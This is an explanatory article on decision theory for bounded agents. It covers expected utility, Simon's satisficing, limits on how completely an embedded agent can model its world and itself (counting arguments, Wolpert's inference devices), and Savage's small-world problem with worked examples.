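# Bounded agents with low-resolution world models: how limited representation affects rational choice

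## What does it mean to choose with a simplified model of the world?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring about. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a single person, though economists also apply the theory to firms and computer scientists apply it to machines. In its standard form, the theory describes an agent that has a full list of its options and of the ways the world might be, and that can follow every consequence to its end. No person, company or computer is like that. Each works from a simplified picture, treating some different possibilities as the same, omitting others, and leaving many consequences unexamined. Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978, introduced the term "bounded rationality" for the kind of rationality available to such agents. His objection to the standard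 theory is still the natural introduction to the subject, but the theory has to be explained before the objection makes sense.

### The parts of a decision

A world model is whatever an agent uses to represent how the world may be and what its acts would lead to, such as a map, a set of equations, a table of probabilities or a rough mental picture of a town. A state is one way the world might be, described as finely as the model allows. Since the statistician Leonard Savage published his decision theory in 1954, the standard way to set out a choice, as Johanna Thoma notes, has been a table of acts and states, with an outcome for each combination of act and state. The states must be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that exactly one of them is true. Mathematicians call such a division of all the possibilities into non-overlapping groups a partition. Partitions can be finer or coarser.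 For example, "weekday or weekend" is a coarser partition of the week than its seven days because it has fewer, larger groups.

A courier must cross a river and can take a bridge or a detour. The bridge may be open or closed and the traffic light or heavy, so there are four possible states. A courier who reaches a closed bridge has to turn around, and the trip then takes 90 minutes regardless of traffic.

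| | Open, light traffic | Open, heavy traffic | Closed, light traffic | Closed, heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Minutes by bridge | 20 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Minutes by detour | 40 | 45 | 40 | 45 |

The probabilities in the table are the courier's credences. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, and over any partition an agent's credences must add up to one:

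Σ P(s) = 1, summing over all states s.

The credence in something broader than a single state is the sum of the credences in the states it includes. For instance, the courier's credence that the bridge is open is 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80.

Credences change as evidence comes in. On the standard account an agent that learns a piece of evidence e replaces its old credence in each state with its credence in that state given e, which it can calculate by Bayes' rule:

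P(s | e) = P(e | s) × P(s) / P(e).

Suppose a gardener gives rain a credence of 0.2 and believes that the barometer falls before 90 percent of rainy days and 30 percent of dry ones. The barometer then falls. In Bayes' rule, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The denominator, the gardener's prior credence that the barometer would fall, is 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42. The new credence in rain is 0.18 / 0.42, or about 0.43. This is more than double the old credence but still less than a half, because most days are dry.

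To choose, an agent needs both beliefs and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it. Ranking the outcomes is not enough, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows with two gambles. One gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and the other gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first looks better. But if the numbers represent only the order of the outcomes, the top outcome could just as well be numbered 10. The second gamble would then average 5 and look better than the first.

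Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, got around this problem by measuring desires with lotteries. If someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam, we can offer them a choice between Bangkok and a lottery for either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until they don't mind which they get. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, but the relative distances between utilities are meaningful.

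Expected utility puts the two halves together. It is the value of an act's possible outcomes, averaged with their probabilities as weights:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s), summing over all states s,

where u(a, s) is the utility of what happens if the agent does a and the state is s. The theory recommends the act for which this sum is largest. (Written this way, the formula suits cases in which the act has no influence on the state. The courier's choice of route does not open or close the bridge.)

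If every minute on the road is equally unwelcome to the courier, utility is just minutes with a minus sign, and the best act is the one with the lowest expected time:

- Bridge: 0.45 × 20 + 0.35 × 30 + 0.05 × 90 + 0.15 × 90 = 37.5 minutes.
- Detour: 0.45 × 40 + 0.35 × 45 + 0.05 × 40 + 0.15 × 45 = 42.5 minutes.

With no further information the courier should take the bridge, although one time in five this will mean a 90-minute trip.

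### What the ideal agent must know

The usual argument for choosing by this formula starts from preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. One condition, transitivity, requires an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, to like C at least as much as A. The standard argument for transitivity is the money pump. An agent that violates it will trade A for B, trade B for C, and then give up C plus a small sum to get A back. Each trade fits the agent's preferences, but it ends up where it began with less money.

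Another condition, completeness, is harder to defend. It requires the agent to be able to compare any two options, but it is not obvious that a rational agent must have a view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach sixty. Many philosophers hold that rationality constrains only the judgments an agent actually makes.

An agent would have to know a great deal to satisfy these seemingly modest conditions on preference in all but a very small world. *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon's Nobel lecture (1978), lists the requirements: the agent must know all the alternatives open to choice; know the consequences of each, or be able to compute them; be certain of its own present and future evaluations of those consequences; and have a single measure on which to compare them, however different in kind they are. Computing consequences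 involves a further requirement, which philosophers call logical omniscience: an agent whose credences obey the probability calculus must recognize everything that follows from what it believes, because the calculus gives every logical truth a credence of 1.

Even storing such an agent's attitudes is out of the question. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* there is a calculation for a robot with opinions about only 50 logically independent propositions. Since the probability of "A and B" does not in general follow from the probabilities of A and of B, the robot's memory must hold a credence for every combination of true and false, which comes to 2^50, or about 1.1 quadrillion numbers, and as many again for utilities. Checking beliefs for consistency runs into the same wall. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out that 140 independent beliefs already give about 1.4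 × 10^42 cases to check, a job that would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*. (The article there describes the cases as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The figure matches 2^140, the number of ways of marking 140 statements true or false.)

Defenders of expected utility have a good reply to part of this, which is that the rule specifies which act to choose but leaves open how the agent arrives at it. Someone at a fork can turn left, turn right, or sit down to compute the expected utility of each turn and then take the better one. If computing takes time or effort, turning left or turning right will generally have a higher expected utility than computing first. Habits, plans and rules of thumb may therefore be ways of doing what the theory recommends with less time and effort,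 as the textbook argues.

This answers the complaint that the theory demands endless calculation, but it doesn't help the person at the fork. An ideal agent doesn't need to calculate because it is already certain of everything its evidence entails, including which road is better. Someone who lacks that certainty and has no reliable habit to fall back on still needs a way to find the right act.

One can also defend the ideal agent as a simplification to start from, like the frictionless plane in physics. Critics answer that physicists later add the friction back in, whereas many philosophers treat their results about ideal agents as final.

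### Simon's objection and satisficing

Simon traced his doubts to fieldwork in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935. The school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds jointly and agreed on the aims of the programme, but they quarrelled constantly over how to split the money between upkeep and play supervision. According to his economics books, the two managers should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. They could not do this because nobody had a measurable relation between spending and results, and the managers' rough notions of it were incompatible. Each had simplified the playground differently. The works administrator saw it as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance.

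Two decades later, Simon developed this doubt into a theory in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He wrote that classical rationality makes "severe demands" on the choosing organism and leaves no room for unanticipated consequences. Simon found no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity perform the computations it requires. He wanted an account of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have.

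Simon's main proposal, which he later named satisficing, is that the agent sets an aspiration level, or a standard for what is good enough, then examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. In the formal version, the utility function takes only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The agent picks out a set of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an act whose possible outcomes all fall inside that set. It doesn't need to rank the outcomes any further, and if every possible outcome of an act is satisfactory, it doesn't need to know their probabilities either.

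Simon tried a simplification like this on chess. He estimated that a position in the middle of a game has about 10^24 legal continuations over the next eight moves by each player. He then searched for a move that led to a clearly won position, dropping a candidate when he found a good reply to it. In each of the two positions he tried, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines. A player using this method looks for a good move without checking whether a better one exists.

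Satisficing ignores differences among satisfactory options. A seller who regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory for a house treats $16,000 and $25,000 alike, though the seller would surely rather have $25,000. Simon answered that the seller may never have both offers at once, because offers often arrive in sequence and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He derived the optimal policy for this situation, in which the lowest price worth accepting on any given day equals the price the seller can expect by holding out and acting optimally from then on. Computing that price requires practically complete knowledge of the probabilities of all future offers. A seller without that knowledge can start with a high price, see what offers come in, and adjust. More generally, Simon suggested that aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when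 they are scarce, which also makes it likely that the search will end.

Economists accommodated the point by treating search as a cost, so that the bounded agent still maximizes utility, net of that cost. Simon had shown in 1956 that search could be treated this way, but he objected that the agent would have to estimate the costs and benefits of further search when the problem is already too complex for it. Satisficing is also incomplete, because it works well only with a sensible aspiration level, and the theory offers little more than an adjustment rule for finding one. The psychology in the 1955 article was only a sketch, based, as Simon acknowledged, on casual observation of how people choose. His early work also kept expected utility as the standard of rational choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* notes. A later proposal, bounded optimality, changes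 the standard from the best act to the best program that an agent's hardware can run.

In his Nobel lecture, Simon said that a decision maker can look for the optimum in a simplified world or for a satisfactory solution in a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. He had taken the first approach in his work on factories that hold stock to smooth out swings in demand. The full problem was too hard to compute, so the model assumed that all costs were quadratic (growing with the square of the deviation from a target). Under that assumption, the best decision rule is linear, and the firm needs to estimate only the averages of future sales to apply it. The rule is optimal for the simplified factory but at best satisfactory for the real one.

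### Three ways a model can be low-resolution

Simon summed up the failures of omniscience as not knowing all the alternatives, uncertainty about outside events, and inability to calculate consequences. The first and third make a model low-resolution, because the problem is in the decision table itself or in what the agent has derived from it. Uncertainty about outside events does not, because the table can include it. The courier does not know whether the bridge is open, but the table covers both possibilities, and expected utility theory was designed for this kind of uncertainty.

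A simplified model may merge states, treating several possibilities as one. In *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (2016), the economist and philosopher Franz Dietrich describes a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. The planner has considered a tsunami but hasn't distinguished waves from the north, south, east and west. This model is coarse, as is that of a courier who considers only whether a bridge is open or closed. Savage called a simplified decision problem like these a small world, and the fully detailed one behind it the grand world. Merging raises the question of when the same act is best under both models, and so which distinctions an agent can safely drop and how many are worth the effort of tracking. It also affects what the agent appears to want, since an agent cannot prefer one outcome to another if its model treats them as the same.

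A planner who has never thought of tsunamis is in a different position, because no state in the model, however broad, includes what may happen. A model can also omit outcomes and acts. For example, people walk along the highway because the path through the park does not occur to them. Dietrich separates cases in which the agent could have considered the possibility but overlooked it or set it aside from those in which the agent cannot imagine it, like a flavour nobody has yet tasted. In both cases, the agent cannot assign a credence to the specific thing it has left out. One problem is what the agent should do with its old credences when it discovers the gap. Another is what happens if it never discovers the gap and keeps learning from evidence with a set of hypotheses that does not contain the truth.

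Finally, an agent may have every relevant state in its model and still not have worked out the consequences. Almost nobody could name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds, even for £100, though almost anyone who can multiply already has the facts that settle the answer, 181 and 457. They need to calculate, and drawing finer distinctions among states of the world would not help. Savage recognised that this was a difficulty for his own theory. To comply with it fully, a person asked to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and was inclined to believe, though he could not prove it, that any such allowance would lead to paradox. The difficulty leaves open what credence a sensible person should have in a digit they have not computed. It is more awkward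 for an agent that is part of its own model, because its own next action is among the consequences it has not yet worked out.

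## Why can no agent hold a complete model of its universe?

To model its world completely, an agent that is part of that world would have to model its own memory, computations and next action. It is also smaller than the world. These facts support several arguments that its model must be incomplete, but "complete" can mean different things. A complete model might represent every possible state of the world separately, assign a credence to each state, fully describe the agent itself, or correctly answer every question about the future. Each kind of completeness fails for a different reason, and some of these failures matter less than others.

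### Counting states

A bit is a single yes-or-no digit, and a memory of m bits can be in 2^m different conditions. Put an agent with such a memory inside a world that takes n bits to describe in full, counting the agent's own m bits among them. The world then has 2^n possible states. In each of these the agent's memory is in exactly one condition, so the average number of world states that go with each condition of the memory is at least

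2^n / 2^m = 2^(n−m).

A world of ten switches has 1,024 possible states. If three of the switches make up the agent's memory, the memory has 8 possible states, so an average of 128 world states share each memory state, or more if some memory states never occur. The agent has the same beliefs in all the world states that share a memory state, whatever code it uses to store those beliefs.

Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated n for the part of the universe within our horizon. The number of bits a physical system can register is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct quantum states available to it, which can be calculated from its maximum entropy. Lloyd calculated that all the matter in this region would have an entropy of about 10^90 bits if it were converted to radiation. Including gravity raises the estimate to about 10^120 bits, but this figure is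 provisional because there is no complete quantum theory of gravity. He deliberately overestimated the memory of all the world's computers in 2001 at 10^21 bits. An agent using all of that memory would have had one bit for every 10^69 bits in this region, leaving gravity out.

Compression can't give each of the universe's 2^n possible states its own code in an agent's m-bit memory, because that memory has only 2^m codes. If some states get their own code, others must share. The universe may be as regular as a file of a trillion zeros, which shrinks to a few words, but the agent could have a separate code for every possibility only if it could rule out almost all of the 2^n states in advance. That would require a very restrictive law of nature and a known starting point, and the agent would still have to work out what follows from them.

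The formula gives an average, and an agent's model can be much more detailed in some areas than in others. An agent can treat every arrangement of the distant galaxies as the same state while still distinguishing many states of its own street.

### Uncertainty costs more than description

Describing one state of a world with 30 yes-or-no variables takes 30 bits. An agent that doesn't know which state the world is in needs far more, because in general it must hold a credence for every possible combination of values. The credences add up to one, so the agent can calculate the last from the others and needs to store 2^30 − 1 = 1,073,741,823 numbers. At four bytes each, they take up about 4 gigabytes, and ten more variables raise this to about 4 terabytes. An agent may therefore have enough memory to describe the exact state of its world but far too little to store a credence for every state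 the world could be in.

Most of the numbers are unnecessary if each variable depends directly on only a few others. A Bayesian network is a diagram of these dependencies, with an arrow into each variable from those that directly influence it. If no variable has more than two incoming arrows, each needs at most four numbers, one for every combination of the two influences' values. The 30-variable world then needs at most 120.

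This solves the storage problem for worlds with the right structure, but the agent still has to compute answers from the network, such as the probability of rain given everything it has observed. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference of this kind is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes, even if the proof is hard to find. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. This conjecture is written P ≠ NP, where P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly.

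Computing probabilities in a network can be as hard as solving logical puzzles. A standard hard problem in NP is deciding whether any combination of values makes a long formula true, for example one with 100 yes-or-no variables. A network can represent this formula with a fair coin for each variable and further nodes that compute the formula from the coins. The probability that the last node is true is above zero exactly when some combination makes the formula true. A method that always computed probabilities in networks quickly could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

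Settling for approximate probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximate inference is NP-hard too, as *Loopy Belief Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (2012) recounts. These hardness results concern the worst case. Chandrasekaran (2012) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* that if P ≠ NP, then for any algorithm there are some network structures on which it takes longer than any fixed power of their size. But in a network shaped like a tree, passing messages between neighbouring variables gives the answer in time proportional to the size of the network, according to *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012). Inference also remains tractable in networks with bounded treewidth, which are close to trees in a precise sense. The hardness results rule out a single method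 that is quick on every network, but an agent in a world with favourable structure may never meet a hard one.

Even a very small decision problem may be too hard to solve quickly. Suppose the courier has only two acts, bridge and detour, and two states, open and closed. A traffic service sends one of two messages. The courier knows the whole program that produces the message, including where it uses random numbers, but has no table of how probable each message is in each state. Liu (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, a preprint from August, that no quick method finds the act with the highest expected utility for every such program, unless one act is best in every state. The proof assumes that P differs from PP, a class that contains all of NP and also problems such as deciding whether a logical circuit outputs "yes" on more than half of its possible inputs.

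The proof turns a problem of that last kind into a choice between two acts. Given any circuit, Liu constructs a message that leaves the agent's credences on a line between two points, one where the first act is better and one where the second is. Their distance along the line, as a share of its length, equals the fraction of inputs on which the circuit outputs "yes", and the best act changes exactly halfway. The choice of an agent that reliably picked the best act would therefore reveal whether the fraction was above a half.

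Accepting a slightly worse act does not help if the guarantee must hold after every message. Assuming P ≠ NP, no quick deterministic method can then guarantee more than the agent could get by ignoring the message. Requiring good performance only on most occasions does help, provided the number of possible messages is not too large. The agent can then run the program many times on its own, count how often each message accompanies each state, and act on the counts. Traffic services do not usually encode logical puzzles in their messages, so Liu's theorem gives little indication of how often a real courier will be stuck. It does show that choosing an act can be intractable even when there are few states and acts.

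### Can an agent fit inside its own head?

So far, being inside the world has mattered only because it makes the agent small. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that it also creates other difficulties. They contrast two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game it might turn out to be. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the world she models and acts on. She has no clean boundary with her environment and is smaller than it. She can think about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

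On their account, this leads to four groups of open problems: what it means for Emmy to choose when her choice is just another fact about the environment, how she can model a world larger than she is, how she can pass her goals on to a successor or to her later self, and how she can keep her own parts from working against each other. Standard theories describe Alexei. The most ambitious is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which considers every environment that a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI, so none of those environments could contain it.

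MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, the web version of the survey's chapter on modelling, states that "an agent can't fit inside its own head." A fully detailed model of the environment would have to include the agent in full detail. The agent's model of itself would then be as big as the whole agent, leaving no room for anything else. The model might also seem to need a model of itself, then a model of that, and so on without end.

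The regress is not a real obstacle, because a program can contain a complete description of itself. Consider this instruction:

Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Someone who obeys it writes out the entire line again. The words occur once as an order and once as material for the order to work on, so the line needs no third copy. Programmers call a program that prints its own text in this way a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 makes the trick general. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) states it as follows: for every computable rule f that turns one program into another, there is a program e such that

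φ_e ≃ φ_f(e),

where φ_e is the function that program e computes and ≃ means that the two programs behave alike. If f turns any text x into the program "print x", then e behaves like "print e", and so prints itself. Other choices of f give programs that measure their own length or build a copy of the machine they run on, as John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton does.

In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2025) applies Kleene's theorem to whole universes. He proves that if a computer can simulate every physical process, we might be living in a simulation that we ourselves are running.

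A vast world may also have a short description. The rules of chess fit on a page, although they allow far too many games for anyone to list. Demski and Garrabrant concede that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions, and so in one sense have exactly the right model, but be able to infer the consequences only very roughly.

These replies leave two things out of reach. The first is the agent's full current state. A quine contains its source code, which stays fixed, but a running program also has working memory, which changes. Suppose an agent with m bits sets aside k of them to record the state of all m. The counting argument now applies inside the agent, and on average at least 2^(m−k) of its possible states share each record. An agent that uses all its bits independently therefore can't hold a complete record of its own state, but some agents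 with restricted memory can. If half the memory is always a copy of the other half, for instance, each half is a perfect record of the whole, but the agent can store only half as much.

The second is everything that follows from the description, worked out in time to use it. Lloyd estimates that simulating the universe's history so far would take at least 10^120 elementary operations, while all the computers in the world had performed at most about 10^31 in the two years before he wrote. Simulating only oneself is no easier in principle. *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) discusses machines with a fixed limit on their running time. Such a machine takes longer to simulate a step than to take it, so it cannot finish simulating its whole run in time. The same holds for any bounded device if simulation uses more of the limited resource.

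Physics may also restrict how well an agent can model itself. In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) used a general model of physical interaction to prove that systems are severely limited in their ability to observe and represent themselves, whatever they are made of.

An agent can therefore contain its own program and perhaps the laws of its world. A separate problem is what the agent should believe about consequences it has not had time to derive.

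### Questions about one's own answer

More memory and faster computers would ease every difficulty so far, but there is one that they would not touch. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map, and they intend to build the road so as to prove it wrong. No map of the final route can be accurate, however much the mapmaker knows about roads. (With cooperative builders who follow the map, any buildable route would be accurate, so the trouble does not come merely from the map's having an effect.)

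Wolpert developed a general theory of such cases in *Physical limits of inference* (2007). He noticed that observing, predicting and remembering all involve setting up an apparatus to answer a question and later getting an answer from it. He defined an inference device as a pair of functions on U, the set of all possible histories of the universe. The setup function X maps each history to the device's setup in that history, including the question put to it. The conclusion function Y maps each history to the device's answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer must occur in at least one history.

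Let Γ be any quantity whose value depends on the history, such as the state of the sky at noon. The device infers Γ if it can be trusted with every question of the form "Is Γ equal to γ?" In symbols, for each possible value γ there must be a setup x such that, in every history u with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 otherwise.

A later and simpler presentation by Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, includes a miniature example with three histories. With the sky as the quantity, it looks like this:

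| History | Setup | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | clear |
| b | 2 | no | clear |
| c | 1 | no | cloudy |

The device answers "Is it clear?" under setup 1, which occurs in histories a and c, and its answer is right in both. It answers "Is it cloudy?" under setup 2, which occurs only in history b, where the sky is clear and the device correctly answers "no". By Wolpert's definition, the device therefore infers the sky. The second answer may seem lucky, and Wolpert agrees that his definition counts accidental successes. Because the standard is so lenient, it is more striking when no device can meet it.

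No device can infer its own conclusion. To do so it would need, among others, a setup for the question "Is your answer to this question no?" In every history with that setup, Y would have to be 1 when Y is −1, and −1 when Y is 1. That is, it would have to satisfy

Y(u) = −Y(u),

which neither 1 nor −1 does. So for every device there is at least one quantity that it cannot infer.

The question does not have to mention the device explicitly. Suppose a computer in a deterministic, classical universe must make a prediction at 11 o'clock about the state of the universe at noon. Let H be the set of noon states that the laws of physics produce from all the possible 11 o'clock states in which the computer's screen shows "yes". The computer is asked whether the universe will be outside H at noon. If it shows "yes", the universe will be inside H. If it shows "no", the universe will be outside H, because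 classical laws are reversible and only the "yes" states lead into H. Either way the answer is wrong. More computing power would not help, and neither would a program that already contains the correct answer, because only the answer on the screen counts.

Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and was uncertain of nothing, past or future. By Wolpert's theorem, no intellect inside the universe could be like that, even if the universe were deterministic. Adding a second intellect for the questions the first cannot answer, and a supervisor to choose between them, would not help, because all three together would count as one device, and there would be a question that device could not answer.

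Wolpert's second theorem is that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other's conclusions. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other, so that neither controls how the other is set up. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes", and at the same time ask Alice whether Bob is not thinking "yes". If Bob is right, their answers match, and if Alice is right, their answers differ, so they cannot both be right. The devices must be distinguishable because this contradiction arises only if we can ask both questions in the same history of the universe. In any group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer the conclusions of all the others.

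The theorem, however, rules out only a guarantee of mutual success. Wolpert showed that when histories have probabilities, two devices can still both be nearly certain to succeed. He measured accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than tossing a coin, using the best setup for each question and averaging over the questions. He constructed two distinguishable devices, each with one common setup and one rare one. In its common setup, a device answers whether the other's answer is "yes", and it is wrong only if the other is in its rare setup. In its rare setup, it answers whether the other's answer is "no", and it is always right. If each rare setup has a probability of 4 percent, both devices have an accuracy of about 0.98, and making the rare setups rarer brings it as close to 1 as one likes.

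A stricter limit applies again if each device has two equally likely setups and one device's setup carries no information about the other's. The product of the two accuracies can then be at most 1/4. One way to reach this limit is for each device to answer one question about the other perfectly and guess at the second, which gives each an accuracy of 1/2.

### What the missing detail costs

Wolpert wrote that Laplace was wrong only "in a limited sense", and that his own limits on inference are often irrelevant because we seldom need a device that can infer everything. For any quantity with three or more possible values, some device can infer it, though his lenient definition of inference makes this easier to satisfy than it sounds. Weather forecasters don't ask whether the universe will avoid the states that follow from their own forecasts. An agent choosing an act is more likely to run into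 the limits, because it might try to predict its own decision.

None of these arguments rules out a useful model, and apart from Wolpert's limit of 1/4, which holds only under special conditions, none gives a figure for the accuracy lost. The counting argument cannot give one because accuracy depends on which information the agent stores, not only on how much. In a world with 1,000 independent bits outside the agent, each equally likely to be one or zero, an agent that stores only the first bit wins every bet on that bit, although each state of its memory corresponds to 2^999 states of the world. If the bet is instead on whether the total number of ones is even, an agent that stores 999 of the bits can only guess, while an agent with one bit of memory wins every time if that bit records whether the total is even.

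## When does a simple model recommend the same choice as a detailed one?

An incomplete model can still lead an agent to the right act, depending on what the agent puts in place of the missing detail. Savage raised this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) and admitted that he could not fully solve it. He approached it through two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it", and thought each was right in its own setting. Someone who always follows the first decides in advance what to do in every case that could arise. *Making decisions in large worlds*, by the economist Ken Binmore, explains that this is feasible in a small world, but that in a large world some decisions cannot be made until the case arises.

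### Savage's small worlds

Savage returned to the problem in section 5.5 of the book. *サヴェジ基礎論における術語Worldについて(9)* (園, 2000) quotes that section paragraph by paragraph, with a commentary in Japanese. Savage wrote that, in principle, a person has only one decision to make, which is how to live, and could make it once and for all. He called this idea an extreme idealization but, lacking a better method, used it "tongue in cheek" to judge smaller decisions.

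In Savage's example, a man named Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. How well each option turns out depends on events Jones can't be sure of, even though the three outcomes look certain. The convertible is more fragile than the sedan, which is worth accepting only if Jones gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm and scenic part of the country. He will wish he had kept the cash if illness in the family causes a financial emergency, and he will be glad he spent it if prices soar.

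The outcomes Jones has in mind are therefore acts in the grand world, because what he gets from owning the convertible depends on which grand-world state is true. Savage accordingly defines a small world by grouping grand-world states into small-world states and listing the small-world consequences, each of which is a grand-world act. A small-world act assigns one of these consequences to each small-world state. A lottery ticket is a simple example, since the draw determines whether Jones wins the sedan, the convertible, $1,000 or nothing.

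Savage wanted to know when an agent could safely apply his theory inside such a world. The theory rests on seven axioms about preferences among acts. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) explains that an agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility, and that only one set of probabilities fits its choices. Two of the axioms separate what the agent believes from what it wants. One requires the agent to rank consequences the same way whichever event occurs. The other requires that an agent who prefers betting on one event over another keep that preference whatever the prize.

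Suppose Jones's preferences satisfy all seven axioms within his small world. The theorem then gives him a small-world utility function and small-world probabilities, and both ought to match those of the grand world. Savage showed that the utilities always match. For example, the utility of the convertible as a small-world consequence equals its expected utility as a grand-world act. The probabilities, however, may not match.

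### How a small world can distort probabilities

Let g and h be two small-world consequences, with h the better of them, and let B be a small-world event. Savage proved that the small-world probability of B is

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where P(B) is the agent's grand-world credence in B, E(h − g) is the expected difference in grand-world utility between the two consequences, and E(h − g | B) is the expected difference given that B is true.

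Suppose Jones has a credence of 0.5 in a sunny summer. Compared with having no car, the convertible is worth 3 units of utility to him in a sunny summer and 1 in a rainy one, so it is worth 2 on average. He is choosing among tickets that win either the convertible or nothing, depending on the weather. By Savage's formula, his small-world probability of a sunny summer is 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75.

This does no harm as long as Jones stays inside the small world. A ticket that wins the convertible if the summer is sunny is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 on the grand-world calculation and 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 on the small-world one. The two calculations agree on every ticket of this kind, so nobody could tell from Jones's choices among them which credence he really has. But he makes mistakes if he uses the 0.75 outside the small world. He might pay $70 for a bet that pays $100 if the summer is sunny, although by his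 real credence it is worth only $50. He also makes mistakes if he combines his real credence with the average value of the car. He would then value the ticket at 0.5 × 2 = 1 and exchange it for a certain prize worth 1.2, although the ticket is worth 1.5.

(Two states are enough to show the arithmetic, but Savage's axioms require infinitely many. In his own example the grand-world states are the points of a square and the small-world states are its vertical lines. The prizes are multiples of a quantity that varies from point to point, and the small-world probabilities lean towards the lines on which that quantity is large.)

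The two sets of probabilities agree when

E(f − g | B) = E(f − g)

for every pair of small-world consequences f and g, and every small-world event B that has a positive probability. In other words, learning something about the small-world state must not change how much better one consequence is than another on average. If the small world already satisfies the axioms, it is enough to check one pair of consequences with different expected utilities. Jones's tickets fail the test because the convertible beats having no car by 3 units in a sunny summer but by only 2 on average.

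Sometimes a failure is easy to notice. Suppose the courier from the earlier example treats "a trip by bridge" and "a trip by detour" as consequences, and light and heavy traffic as the states. On average the bridge is 13 minutes faster in light traffic but 3 minutes slower in heavy traffic, so the ranking reverses, which violates an axiom. Jones gets no such warning, because he prefers the convertible to nothing in any weather. A cash prize might expose the distortion. He would rather bet on sun than on rain when the prize is a convertible, but would be indifferent when it is cash, which also violates an axiom. The test works only if cash is worth the same to him in sunny and rainy summers.

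Savage was dissatisfied with his condition because he saw no way to check it "without taking the grand world much too seriously". It holds if two small-world consequences have different values that stay fixed whatever happens in the grand world. But to be sure a prize's value is fixed, one would have to know what else in the grand world could affect it, and even $1,000 loses value during inflation. The condition is much more plausible for an ordinary lottery, since the number drawn from a drum has no bearing on how much a car would improve the winner's life. More generally, it holds when the small-world events are statistically independent of everything that affects the value of the prizes.

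Savage thought there was little danger of being misled in practice, but he saw the lack of a usable test as a reason for caution. An agent could follow the axioms inside its small world and still mistake the distorted probabilities there for its real ones.

### Averages and typical values

The distortion arises because Savage's theory gives each consequence one utility, which must serve in every state. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey took a different approach in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, values attach to combinations of an act and a state, so a convertible in a sunny summer and a convertible in a rainy one can have different values. For an act A and any partition into cells X,

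V(A) = Σ P(X | A) × V(A and X), summing over all cells X,

where P(X | A) is the probability of X given that the agent does A. (Jeffrey assigns probabilities to acts as well as to states, which makes his framework one way to include the agent in its own model.)

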